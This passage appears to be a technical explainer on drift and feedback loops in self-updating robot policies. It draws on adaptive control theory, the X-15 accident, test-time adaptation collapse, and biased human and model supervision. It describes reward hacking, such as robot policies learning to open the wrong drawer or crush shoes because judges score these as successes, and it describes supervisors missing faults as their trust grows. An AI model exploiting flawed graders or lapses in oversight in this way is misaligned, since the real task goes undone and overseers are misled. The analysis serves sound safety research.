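A rare safety skill is especially easy to lose without anyone noticing. Suppose a policy has 100 skills, one of which is stopping when a hand reaches into the box. If that skill falls from 95% to zero while each of the others improves by one percentage point, the average success rate goes up slightly. If a hand reaches in once in 2,000 episodes, a test of 300 ordinary episodes has only about a 14% chance of including such a case.

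Random replay can also leave out a rare but important episode. If one of 500 recorded episodes shows the hand and engineers keep 25 at random, that episode has a 5% chance of being kept. They would have to keep it deliberately and test the skill separately before each update. If the skill were lost, someone would have to notice that the robot no longer stops before they could restore it. Retraining might then be quick, since π0 regained forgotten LIBERO tasks in about 6 to 10% of the original training steps, but that retraining used the full set of old demonstrations.

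## Why can a self-updating policy drift when its surroundings stay the same?

*Drift* is the gradual movement of a policy away from good behaviour over many updates, when no change in its task or surroundings calls for it. It differs from forgetting, which starts when the robot meets something new, such as boots in a warehouse that used to ship only shoes. Few robots have updated themselves for long enough to show much drift, but control engineers have worked with self-adjusting machines for about seventy years.

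A *controller* compares what a machine is doing with what it should be doing and issues commands to reduce the difference. An *adaptive controller* also changes its own settings as it runs. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) traces the field to autopilot design in the 1950s, because fixed settings could suit a fast aircraft over only a small part of its range of speeds and altitudes. An early method, the MIT rule of 1958, adjusts each setting slightly in the direction that reduces the current error. Neural networks are still trained on much the same principle. Like a robot that learns from its own deployment, an adaptive controller learns from data that its own commands produced.

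### A perfect prediction from a wrong estimate

Take a motor whose speed y depends on the command u:

y = θu + d.

The gain θ is how much speed each unit of command produces, and d is a small constant disturbance, such as a slight slope under the wheels. The true values are θ = 1 and d = 0.05. The controller knows neither, and its model leaves out d altogether. It keeps an estimate θ̂ of the gain, predicts a speed of θ̂u, measures the error e = y − θ̂u, and updates

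θ̂ ← θ̂ + γue,

where γ sets the size of the steps.

Suppose the commands stay at 0.01, so the speed is 0.01 + 0.05 = 0.06. Even if the estimate starts at the correct value of 1, the controller predicts 0.01 and finds an error of 0.05. A higher gain is the only explanation its model allows, so the estimate climbs until the error reaches zero, at

θ̂ = θ + d/u = 1 + 0.05/0.01 = 6.

The prediction is now perfect, but the estimate is six times too large, even though neither the motor nor the slope has changed. If someone then asks for a speed of 6, the controller sends a command of 1 and the motor runs at 1.05. If the disturbance were −0.05, the estimate would settle at −4, and the controller would run the motor backwards when asked to go forwards.

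The estimate drifts slowly because each update closes only a fraction γu² of the remaining gap. When γ = 1, that fraction is one ten-thousandth, so the estimate needs about 7,000 updates to get halfway from 1 to 6. A single command of 1 then brings it back to 1.05. An engineer who watched only the prediction error would have seen it fall steadily until the failure.

### Persistent excitation

More data from the same command would not have helped, even if the controller had also estimated d. Each command of 0.01 gives the same equation, 0.01θ + d = 0.06, which both the correct pair (θ = 1, d = 0.05) and the wrong pair (θ = 6, d = 0) satisfy. A command of 0.02 rules out the wrong pair, because the resulting speed is 0.07 and the wrong pair would give 0.12.

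*Persistent excitation* is the condition that a machine's inputs keep varying enough to determine all the unknowns. To state it exactly, let φ_t be the column of numbers that multiply the unknowns at time t, here u and 1. There must be some window length N and some α > 0 such that, for every starting time t,

φ_tφ_tᵀ + … + φ_{t+N−1}φ_{t+N−1}ᵀ ≥ αI,

where I is the identity matrix. The inequality means that every window contains at least a minimum amount of information about every combination of the unknowns. A constant command fails this test however long the window is.

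Small variations are sometimes enough. If the original controller's commands alternate between 0.01 and −0.01, the disturbance pushes the estimate up at one step and down by the same amount at the next, so the bias cancels.

But a controller that has to hold a motor at a steady speed can't keep varying that speed in order to learn. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026), a survey of the two fields, notes that generating informative data can conflict with the main aim of keeping a system on target. Annaswamy and Fradkov trace this dilemma to Feldbaum, who argued in 1960 that a good command has to probe the machine to learn about it, but cautiously enough to keep it stable.

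Many adaptive controllers nevertheless keep a machine on target without persistent excitation, which the survey counts as a notable achievement. In the motor example, an estimate of 6 turns a requested speed of 0.06 into a command of 0.01, and the motor does run at 0.06. The wrong estimate is harmless as long as the requested speed stays the same.

### Instability and bursting

Early proofs of stability assumed that a controller's model was correct except for a few unknown parameters. But real machines bend, lag behind their commands and face outside disturbances. In 1982, Rohrs and colleagues showed that these effects could make the standard update rules fail, even when the disturbances were bounded.

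A delay is enough to show how this can happen. Suppose the motor controller is meant to remove 75% of the remaining speed error at each step. A disturbance of −0.005, with commands steady at 0.01, drags its estimate of the gain from 1 down to 0.5. It now changes its commands by twice as much as it should and removes 150% of the error. That overshoots, but the error still halves at each step. If each measurement also arrives one step late, which the model leaves out, the speed error x follows

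x_{t+1} = x_t − 1.5x_{t−1},

and oscillates in swings that grow by about 22% a step. At the intended 75%, the swings would have died away despite the delay.

Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) linked instability of this kind to small neglected lags, and pointed out that feedback systems with fixed settings don't show it. A fixed controller with the right gain would have stayed stable indefinitely despite the late measurements, whereas the adaptive one became unstable only after it had drifted.

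Large swings also produce informative data, which move the estimate back towards 1. The oscillation dies down, the commands become small and steady again, and the drift restarts. Control engineers call this pattern *bursting*. *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (Anderson, 1985) reports it in several widely used algorithms and proposes ways to avoid it. A machine may run quietly for a long time between bursts, so a short trial can easily miss the problem.

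### Changing the update rule

If engineers can't make the data more informative, they can restrict what the controller does with them. Three standard restrictions would all have helped the motor with a disturbance of 0.05 and commands of 0.01:

- A *dead zone* skips the update when the error is small, say 0.05 or less. An estimate that starts at 1 then stays there. The controller also misses real changes: if wear halves the true gain, the error is 0.045 and the estimate doesn't move.
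- *Bounds* keep the estimate within a range that engineers consider possible. With limits of 0.5 and 2, it would stop at 2 instead of 6. This requires knowing the range in advance.
- *Leakage* pulls the estimate back towards a trusted value θ₀ at each step:

θ̂ ← θ̂ + γ[ue − σ(θ̂ − θ₀)].

With θ₀ = 1 and σ = 0.001, the estimate settles at 1.45. If the true gain then doubles to 2, the estimate rises only to 1.55 while commands stay at 0.01, but it reaches 2.05 once commands are around 1. The pull outweighs weak data but not strong data, as an engineer would want. However, it also slows learning from weak data, even when those data contain a real change.

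Annaswamy and Fradkov compare such modified update rules with *regularisation* in machine learning, which adds a penalty, for example on large weights, to the quantity that training reduces.

### The X-15 accident

Some adaptive controllers flew before most of this theory existed. The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968, and the third one built had an adaptive flight control system, the MH-96. *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2008) describes how the system set its gains, which determined how strongly the control surfaces responded to errors in the aircraft's rotation. High gains improved handling, but gains that were too high caused oscillation. The MH-96 measured oscillation at around half a cycle per second, lowered the gains when it exceeded a threshold and raised them when it didn't. By design, this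 kept the aircraft near the edge of instability. Pilots generally rated the MH-96 at least as highly as the fixed-gain systems on the other two aircraft.

On 15 November 1967 Major Michael Adams took the third aircraft to 266,000 feet. According to NASA's short biography *Michael J. Adams*, an electrical disturbance during the climb distracted him and slightly degraded control. The aircraft turned slowly off its heading until it was descending at right angles to its flight path, then went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. It came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, and Adams had a good chance of landing it. But the MH-96 began to oscillate, so it could not reduce the pitching as the air thickened. The aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet and Adams died.

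In NASA's account, the accident board attributed the loss of heading to the pilot's distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo, and held the adaptive controller, the MH-96, responsible for the last step, the break-up. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, also attributes the aircraft's destruction to oscillations induced by the controller, but spreads the responsibility more widely. The aircraft began to break up 17 seconds after the oscillations started. Arcing in an experiment that nobody had tested for flight conditions caused the electrical disturbance, and ground controllers told Adams that he was doing well when they had clear signs of malfunction. The MH-96 had a known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain, and Adams had not switched it off when he took manual control. Doing so would probably have prevented the final oscillation.

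Dydek and colleagues suggest that the MH-96's inability to cope with a damaged control surface could explain the spin as well as the break-up. They simulated the flight with a sudden 80% loss of effectiveness in one control surface, which the electrical disturbance might have caused. The simulated aircraft drifted about 15 degrees off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and went into a spin, and the controller's gains began to oscillate.

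In the simulation, unlike the real flight, the planned rocking of the wings was not excessive. The simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, so the simulation can't reproduce the final dive in which the real one broke apart. The 80% loss is an assumption. A modern adaptive controller survived the same simulated failure, and Dydek and colleagues concluded that it would have flown all 200 or so missions safely, but one simulated scenario isn't enough evidence for that. Their later article, *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), more cautiously examines how the aircraft and controller "might have led" to the crash.

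*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes this as the only aerospace accident until then to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. The air pressure on the aircraft changed enormously within minutes, so this wasn't a case of drift in unchanged surroundings. But the MH-96 shared one weakness with the motor. It raised its gains whenever it measured little oscillation, and a low reading didn't prove that higher gains were safe.

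### Image classifiers that collapse

Neural networks can drift in much the same way. An image classifier sorts photographs into categories, and its accuracy usually drops when fog or camera noise spoils them. Test-time adaptation updates the classifier on the spoiled images without any labels. A well-known method, Tent, reduces the *entropy* of the classifier's answers,

H = −Σ p_c log p_c,

where p_c is the probability it gives to category c. Entropy is zero when the classifier is certain. If it gives a blurred animal a 60% chance of being a dog and 40% of being a wolf, training pushes the 60% upwards, whichever animal it is. This helps if most of the classifier's best guesses are right. But a classifier that confidently calls every image a dog also has zero entropy, just as the motor controller had zero prediction error with an estimate of 6.

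*RDumb* (Press, Schneider and colleagues, 2023) tested how long such methods stay useful. It used streams of 7.5 million images in which one kind of damage gradually changes into another, and kept the difficulty constant so that harder images would not explain a fall in accuracy. With 64 images per update, each stream allows about 117,000 updates. The paper calls a model *collapsed* if its accuracy falls below that of the same model without updates.

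The paper's own method, RDumb, restores the original weights after every 1,000 updates and otherwise adapts much like an existing method, ETA. The table gives average accuracy in per cent at three difficulty levels.

| Method | Protection against collapse | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Not needed | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Tent | None | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | None | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
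| CoTTA | Restores a random 0.1% of weights at each update | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| EATA | Pulls weights towards their original values | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | Restores all weights every 1,000 updates | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

EATA's pull is a form of leakage, and it worked well here. On a different type of network, however, EATA scored 38.5% at medium difficulty, compared with 42.0% for the unchanged model and 50.2% for RDumb. The strength of a pull has to suit the network, whereas RDumb's full reset removes accumulated changes whatever caused them.

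A shorter test would have given the wrong impression of ETA. On an older benchmark with a tenth as many images, ETA reached 43.8%, compared with 18.0% without updates, and showed no sign of trouble.

Resets also discard useful learning along with the errors. In *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*, Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) observed that this makes RDumb's accuracy drop sharply after each reset and take time to recover. Their method resets only when collapse seems likely. It averages the classifier's outputs over a batch and measures how far they concentrate on a few categories. If the concentration rises above its own running average, the method resets the layers nearest the output, where errors from bad labels tend to appear first. It resets more layers the further the concentration is above average. With an extra term that recovers important earlier learning,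 the full method beat the best earlier result on the hard streams by 44%. This is presumably a relative gain, since the earlier accuracy there was under 10%.

This warning sign would be difficult to use on a robot. A narrow range of answers suggests a fault in a classifier that receives varied photographs, but a robot that packs shoes all day should make nearly the same movements even when it is working properly.

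Collapse isn't inevitable, at least over short periods. In August 2026 Guha Majumdar and Saha, in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, ran three methods through 256 batches of damaged images without a reset and found no collapse. Tent's accuracy on one kind of noise even rose from 74.4% to 76.4% when that noise returned later in the stream. But 256 batches is only about a quarter of the interval between RDumb's resets and 0.2% of the length of a stream used by Press and colleagues. The images also came from a simpler collection, with 10 categories instead of 1,000. The result may be reassuring about an hour or a day of updates, but it is weak evidence about a year of them.

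EATA remained stable in this study largely because it hardly learned. Across 75 combinations of damage type and severity, its accuracy differed by an average of 0.09 percentage points from that of a method that trains no weights and only recalculates the statistics the network uses to rescale its internal signals. EATA ignores an image if the similarity between the classifier's answer and its average past answer exceeds 0.05. When past answers cover 1,000 categories evenly, a confident answer has a similarity of about 0.03 to the average and passes. With 10 categories, the similarity is about 0.32, so the filter probably rejected nearly everything. Stable accuracy therefore doesn't show whether a safeguard prevented drift only by preventing learning.

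Updating with Tent also gave slightly worse results than not updating in 6 of the 75 conditions, mostly where the damage was mild and the original classifier was already so accurate that updates could improve it little. The two-jointed arm in JEPA-TTT also lost accuracy when it kept learning while its dynamics stayed the same.

### Anchors in robot learning

Robot learning has its own versions of resets and leakage. An *anchor* is a fixed policy, or a fixed set of weights, that limits how far updates can move the current policy. RECAP restarts from the pretrained checkpoint each round, which works like a reset. Amin and colleagues found this useful against drift, and they restart the value function in the same way.

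Unlike RDumb, RECAP loses little when it resets, because it trains the fresh copy on all the data collected for the task so far. A single round of this training takes up to 520 hours on one high-end processor. A robot that resets mid-shift can't repeat that much training, so it would lose what it had learned since the last reset.

The AgiBot fleet's fixed reference policy acts more like leakage. A limit on the size of each update would not have the same effect, because each update starts from where the last one ended and small changes can compound. If every update can make a movement at most 1.2 times as likely, 25 updates can make it about 95 times as likely. A movement that the robot once made in one attempt in 1,000 could then appear in nearly one in ten.

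An anchor also limits good changes. Suppose the reference policy picks up a shoe by the laces once in 1,000 attempts, and the critic correctly scores this grip at 1 and all others at 0. In Wang and colleagues' formula, a lower λ gives high-scoring movements a larger bonus. With λ = 0.5, the new policy would use the laces in only 0.7% of attempts, even though the critic strongly favours them. With λ = 0.1, it would use them in 96%, but it would also be far more sensitive to the critic's mistakes. Overrating a movement by 0.2 multiplies its odds by about 1.5 when λ = 0.5 and by about 7.4 when λ = 0.1. No setting of λ makes rare good movements easy to learn while keeping rare bad ones hard to learn, because the formula distinguishes them only by the critic's score.

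RECAP's comparison with PPO on T-shirts and shorts is consistent with the idea that tight limits on updates hinder improvement. Amin and colleagues had to restrict PPO's updates tightly to keep training stable on recorded data, and the resulting policy struggled to improve on its starting point. However, PPO normally learns from fresh attempts, so the recorded data may have hurt it as much as the tight limit did.

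Anchoring a policy to its pretrained checkpoint does not correct bad data. A policy retrained from that checkpoint on the same wrong labels will learn the same faults again.

### How far the comparison with control theory goes

The motor has one unknown number with a physical meaning, so an engineer can tell that a gain of 6 is absurd. A VLA has billions of weights, and nobody knows a sensible range for most of them. Many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour, so training has no single correct set to find. Persistent excitation therefore doesn't carry over as a condition for finding the true parameters. A weaker version still applies, in that recordings of one kind of box don't determine what the policy will do with another kind.

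Errors also spread differently in the motor and the VLA. A wrong gain in the motor affects every command in proportion to its size, so one large command reveals the error. A VLA may go wrong only with shiny boxes on the left side of the bench, and a hundred tests elsewhere would not reveal that. Control engineers can sometimes prove that a modified update rule keeps the errors bounded, but only when they know the form of the machine's equations. No comparable proof exists for a VLA that packs shoes from camera images.

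The growing oscillations in the motor and the X-15 also depended on updates or corrections that came quickly compared with the machine's own motion. Test-time training comes closest to this condition, since its updates change the robot's next movements. RECAP changes its policy only between rounds, so it can't set off this kind of oscillation within an attempt, though it could still get worse from round to round.

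No one yet knows how quickly a large robot policy drifts without an anchor. RECAP's published experiments stop after two rounds, and the AgiBot fleet's online learning stops after four hours. ETA looked sound through 750,000 images, and its failure appeared only in a longer test.

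## How does a policy distort the data it learns from?

The motor controller drifted because its commands never varied. A robot policy can itself cause the same lack of variety, because its actions determine what the robot records. A success judge and the supervisors then influence which recordings the next policy learns from, and that policy produces the next batch. In this *feedback loop*, a small bias can grow from round to round.

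### Narrowing

Suppose a robot has two ways of picking up a shoe. It uses grasp A in 60% of attempts and grasp B in 40%. Grasp A works 90% of the time and grasp B 80%. After each round, engineers train a new policy to imitate only the successful attempts.

Out of 100 attempts, A produces 54 successes and B produces 32. The odds of A therefore rise from 60:40 to 54:32, which is a factor of 0.9/0.8 = 1.125, and they rise by the same factor every round:

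odds of A after n rounds = 1.5 × 1.125ⁿ.

B's share falls to about 17% after ten rounds and 6% after twenty. Meanwhile the overall success rate rises from 86% to 89%, so the engineers see steady progress.

For most shoes the change is an improvement. But suppose 1% of orders are soft slippers that only B can lift. If the policy handles slippers like any other shoe, it now tries B on 6% of them instead of 40%. That lowers overall success by about a quarter of a percentage point, which is hidden by the gain of more than three points. A policy that recognised slippers could learn to use B on them, because every successful slipper recording shows B. However, 1,000 attempts include only ten slippers, which yield about three successes in the first round and an average of 0.5 in the twentieth.

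Reinforcement learning can narrow a policy even when two grasps are equally good. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse a simplified policy that chooses directly between outcomes. If training gradually raises the average reward, the probabilities p_i and p_j of two outcomes change according to

d/dt log(p_i/p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j,

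where a_i is the amount by which the reward for outcome i exceeds the current average. Each outcome's push is multiplied by its own probability, so the more common one gets the larger push.

Suppose A and B both earn the full reward, but half of all attempts initially end in a third outcome, a dropped shoe. If A starts with 60% of the successes, then under the equation its share rises to about 73% by the time drops have fallen to 5% of attempts. Sinha and colleagues call the eventual collapse onto one outcome inevitable, but in this example it would be very slow, because a_i shrinks towards zero as the drops disappear. If every outcome earned the same reward from the start, the odds wouldn't change.

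Sinha and colleagues' remedy is to divide each reward by the probability of its outcome, so that each outcome's probability becomes proportional to its reward. With rewards of 0.9 for A and 0.8 for B, a robot would end up using A 53% of the time and B 47%. It would succeed about 85% of the time on average, compared with 90% if it always used A. In a small grid world, the method kept several solutions in use, while ordinary training settled on one. They also applied it to language models and molecule design, but not to robots, where someone would first have to decide which movements count as different outcomes.

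Some direct evidence of narrowing in robot policies comes from *ExToken* (Kong, Qing and colleagues, 2026), which trained a variant of OpenVLA by reinforcement learning on simulated household tasks and used a video model to measure how similar the policy's attempts were. Similarity rose steadily during training, while the success rate levelled off early. The researchers then collected 1,024 attempts per training step and discarded the half that were most alike. Training on the remaining 512 worked as well as training on all 1,024, and much better than training on 512 unfiltered attempts. This saves computing but no robot time, since the robot still has to make all 1,024 attempts.

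To get varied attempts without waste, ExToken sorts the human demonstrations into six styles and tells the policy which one to use in each practice attempt. On a physical robot that folded clothes, it succeeded in 90% of trials with unfamiliar garments, compared with 70% for the method it builds on, though each figure comes from only 20 trials. This fits DRIVE's finding that rewarding variety helped in held-out conditions.

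### Mislabelling

Imitating successes requires knowing which attempts succeeded. Suppose a success judge accepts 95% of real successes and wrongly accepts 20% of failures. If the policy succeeds with probability q, the share of failures in the accepted data is

0.2(1 − q) / [0.2(1 − q) + 0.95q].

If the policy succeeds in 90% of attempts, 2% of the accepted attempts are actually failures. At 50% success the share is 17%, and at 10% it is 65%. The judge is equally accurate in all three cases, but a weaker policy produces more failures for it to accept by mistake. The labels are therefore least reliable where the policy is weakest, which is usually in unfamiliar situations.

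An average can also hide this. Suppose 95% of a robot's work is familiar, with 90% success, and 5% is unfamiliar, with 10% success. Failures then make up only 3% of all accepted episodes, but nearly two-thirds of those from unfamiliar work. A random audit of 100 accepted episodes would include only one or two from unfamiliar work.

A judge may also become less accurate on unfamiliar cases. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning*, trained a judge to score a driving model's reasoning and actions. Its scores correlated with human scores at 0.72 on the first set of test cases. As the driving model improved, the researchers collected harder cases from its remaining failures. The correlation on those cases was 0.07, barely better than random scoring.

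Random errors by the judge would slow learning without reversing it. The example judge is still 4.75 times as likely to accept a success as a failure, so a policy that copied the accepted episodes exactly would raise its success rate from 10% to 35%, then 71%, then 92% over three rounds. The outcome is very different if the errors are concentrated in one kind of failure.

The shoe-packing robot described earlier sometimes crushes the toe of a shoe but still gets the lid shut. At first, it packs 10% of shoes properly, crushes 10% and obviously fails with the other 80%. The judge can't detect a crushed toe, so it accepts those attempts as often as real successes, 95% of the time. It accepts about 11% of the obvious failures, which keeps its overall acceptance rate for failures at 20%. After three rounds of copying the accepted attempts, the obvious failures have almost vanished. The robot now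 packs about half its shoes properly and crushes the rest, so success and damage have both risen fivefold. Deliberately corrupted recordings could spread in the same way if the judge accepted them.

### Robots that open the wrong drawer

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CriticHack*, observed this pattern in a robot arm that had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. They trained the policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards from Robometer, a model that scores robot videos against an instruction. They then used the simulator's record of the drawers to check what really happened.

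The success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points from 17.2%, but the rate at which the robot opened the upper drawer instead rose by 10.9 points from 14.1%. When the reward came from the simulator's record, success rose by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, which could be chance. A second scoring model, RoboReward-8B, had about the same effect as Robometer.

The fault also appeared on hardware. The table shows how the policies performed on a real arm after training in simulation, with 120 trials per row.

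| Training reward | Opened the right drawer | Opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's record | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer with edited images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

Robometer scored successes above wrong-drawer failures only 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Engineers who tested it beforehand would probably still have trusted it, because a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. That figure was high because most failures were attempts in which the robot achieved very little, and those are easy to recognise.

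Luo and colleagues explain the result with a formula of the same form as the AgiBot fleet's target, applied to whole attempts. Training multiplies the starting policy's probability for each attempt by a factor that increases with the attempt's score. When a strong penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point, a type of outcome becomes more common if its average score exceeds that of the attempts it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures averaged 0.61 and successes 0.64, compared with 0.32 for all attempts together, so both became more common. A stronger penalty only slows this down, so anchoring a policy to its starting point doesn't remove the fault.

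Luo and colleagues also used the formula to predict results in advance for a second task, in which the robot had to stack a red cube and ignore a similar decoy. They correctly predicted that training with Robometer would increase wrong stacks in one of three arrangements. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two.

Engineers can use this to check a judge before they train with it. They run the current policy only a few hundred times, have people label the kinds of failure, and see whether the judge scores any kind above the relevant average. The check's predictions were correct in all nine of the paper's studies, and Luo and colleagues made seven of those predictions before training. The check can't catch a kind of failure that nobody thinks to label, such as the crushed toe.

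Their fix changes the images that Robometer scores. After each simulated attempt, the computer puts every object that the instruction doesn't mention back in its original place, redraws the scene and sends the new image to Robometer. Opening the wrong drawer then earns nothing. A robot in a warehouse has no simulator state to reset, so someone would have to edit the video instead.

Missing details in the video also cause scoring errors. *SOLE-R1* lists brief events that a scoring model misses, objects partly out of view, and scenes that look nearly finished. A crushed toe inside a closed box could easily fall into the second group.

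### What supervisors notice

Human corrections are also biased, because people can correct only what they notice. Suppose a robot jams 50 times in 1,000 attempts and crushes 50 toes. Its supervisor corrects 45 of the jams, which stop work, but only 5 of the crushed toes. Jams then account for 90% of the corrections, although they are only half of the failures.

The next policy jams 10 times and still crushes 50 toes. Because the robot now rarely stops, the supervisor watches it less closely and corrects only 5 jams and 1 crushed toe. Interventions have fallen by 88%, from 50 to 6, but faults have fallen by only 40%, from 100 to 60. Uncorrected faults have risen from 50 to 54. If training treats uncorrected attempts as good, the next dataset will have more faults labelled as good than the last. For the same reason, a falling intervention rate is weak evidence of progress. Weave's 42% drop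 in missed grasps is more convincing than its halved interventions, provided the count of missed grasps doesn't depend on who was watching.

Several studies support parts of this example. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot arm through three tasks, producing about 200,000 recorded steps. People tended to step in when the robot had recently stopped making progress, and the quality of its latest action hardly predicted when they would. A movement that damages a shoe without slowing the job down would therefore be unlikely to prompt a correction.

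*Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) similarly reports that novices supervising a mobile robot relied on obvious signs, such as the robot stopping, while experts let it continue for longer and stepped in when they detected inefficiency or failure.

In the experiment by Teegavarapu and colleagues, human corrections were worse on average than ordinary demonstrations and didn't consistently bring the robot closer to success. Sometimes a person corrected towards a different solution, such as gripping from the right when the policy was learning to grip from the left. These results count against RECAP's rule of labelling every human correction as positive.

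Their alternative, Q-OIL, gives a bonus b to corrected steps as a hint about what to try. An ordinary critic would pass that bonus back to earlier steps, so a fumble that led a person to take over would look valuable, and the robot would learn to ask for help by failing. Q-OIL prevents this with two critics. One learns only from the task reward, and the other, which guides the policy, trains towards

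r + b + γQ_task(s′, a′)

on corrected steps, with b left out elsewhere. The later value comes from the task critic, so the bonus stays on the step where the person acted. As interventions become rarer, the bonus fades out.

People step in less often when they trust the robot more. Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024), in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, fitted a statistical model to data from 33 people who supervised a simulated robot collecting objects from shelves. On difficult objects, the robot failed in 25% of its unaided attempts. Supervisors let it go ahead 94% of the time when their trust was high and 43% of the time when it was low. At those rates, 100 difficult cases would produce about 24 failures under high trust and about 11 under low trust. The 43% figure is uncertain by about 15 percentage points, and the model estimates trust partly from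 the interventions themselves, although its estimates did rise with people's own ratings.

Evidence over longer periods comes from cars. In *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*, ten volunteers drove a Volvo that could steer within its lane and control its speed. The volunteers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start, according to Ian Reagan of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, quoted in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Study Underlines the Perils of Driver Disengagement* (2020). A follow-up, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, found that disengagement increased over the month in two of the three groups, while the third was highly distracted throughout.

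A Yale experiment points the other way. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people supervise an arm that put coloured shapes into matching holes. Without correction, the arm would have succeeded in either 75% or 25% of trials. When its movements were easy to follow, people corrected the more competent arm about a second earlier, and after smaller deviations. The researchers suggest that people expect more of a capable robot and give a clumsy one the benefit of the doubt.

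These findings may be compatible. The Yale participants supervised 64 trials in one session, and their pay seemed to depend on the robot's success. Even the competent arm needed correcting at least every few minutes. A supervisor whose robot fails once a day has much more opportunity to stop watching. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper on measuring this tendency, cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when a system was less reliable. Measuring the loop directly would require following the supervisors of a learning robot for months, which no study here did.

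### Stable policies and optimal policies

Perdomo and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, provide a general theory of models that change their own data. They write D(θ) for the data that appear when a model with parameters θ is in use, and ℓ(z; θ) for its loss on an example z. Repeated retraining fits each model to the data that the last one produced:

θ_{t+1} = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ_t).

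A model is *performatively stable* if retraining on the data its deployment produces gives the same model. It is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest possible loss after accounting for its effect on the data. Neither property implies the other.

Suppose a robot grips reusable boxes with force θ. Hard grips wear the boxes smooth, so they come to need a force of z = 1 + 0.5θ. The loss is (θ − z)² + 0.5z, where the last term is the cost of wear. Each retraining matches the force to the current boxes without accounting for how the new force will change them. Starting from 1, the force rises to 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on towards 2, where retraining no longer changes it. The total loss at that point is 1.

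A force of 1.5 would give a lower loss, about 0.94. The grip would be slightly too weak for the boxes, which would need 1.75, but they would wear less. Retraining can never settle at 1.5, because the boxes in use would always appear to need a firmer grip.

Perdomo and colleagues also prove when retraining converges. The loss must curve upwards by at least some amount γ as θ changes, and its slope must change by no more than β for each unit of change in the data. If ε measures how far the data move for each unit of change in θ, retraining approaches a stable point whenever

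ε < γ/β,

and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. In the box example γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.5, so the distance halves every round. If wear were greater, with z = 1 + 1.2θ, the force would go from 1 to 2.2 to 3.64 and keep growing.

The loss of a large neural network doesn't curve upwards everywhere in its weights, so the guarantee doesn't cover a VLA. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) partly addresses this by treating the data as a response to the model's predictions instead of its weights, but it deals with classifiers. The distinction between stable and optimal is still useful. A robot that uses only grasp B records only B and learns B again, so it is stable, even though A works better on most shoes. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that stable models can be far from optimal and gives methods for seeking the optimum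 directly. For a robot fleet, that would involve trying policies that the current data do not favour.

In Perdomo and colleagues' theory, the data change between rounds. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer and colleagues, 2021) studies the change within a single attempt, where each action affects the next observation. It distinguishes three levels of difficulty. In the easiest problems, the policy can copy the expert almost perfectly and ordinary demonstrations are enough. In the hardest, the robot reaches situations that the demonstrations never include, so it needs an expert to respond to them, as in DAgger.

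Between these is what the paper calls a "Goldilocks" regime, where demonstrations include every kind of situation the robot reaches, but in the wrong proportions. Training can then give each recorded situation s the weight

w(s) = (how often the policy reaches s) / (how often the expert reached s).

If the robot tips shoes over ten times as often as the expert did, each demonstration of righting a shoe gets ten times the weight. If the expert never tipped a shoe over, there are no such demonstrations to weight. Some of Spencer and colleagues' methods also need the expert to be able to recover from a mistake in a single step, which they acknowledge is often a very strong requirement.

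### Rise and collapse in a language model

A feedback loop can also undo its own gains even when the grader is sound. In the clearest example, Lin (2026, *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress*) trained a language model with seven billion weights on competitive programming problems, rewarding each program that passed an automatic grader. The model's success rate rose from 25% to 81% in the first 50 training steps, then fell almost to zero by step 200. The tasks and the reward stayed the same throughout, so the fall wasn't forgetting caused by training on a new task.

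That curve comes from one run, but the same rise and fall appeared in shorter runs with several random starting points and with a smaller model. Lin suggests that training first strengthened useful habits and then narrowed the model until it lost its broader ability to write code. Penalties for moving away from earlier weights or behaviour did not prevent the collapse.

Early stopping helped. Over ten short rounds, Lin compared starting each round from the best checkpoint of the previous one with always continuing from the last checkpoint. The final success rate averaged 22.2% with the best checkpoints and 11.8% with the last ones. GRPO, a newer algorithm, reached 20.7% without early stopping. Combining GRPO with early stopping gave 17.0%, because one of the three runs fell to zero in its last round.

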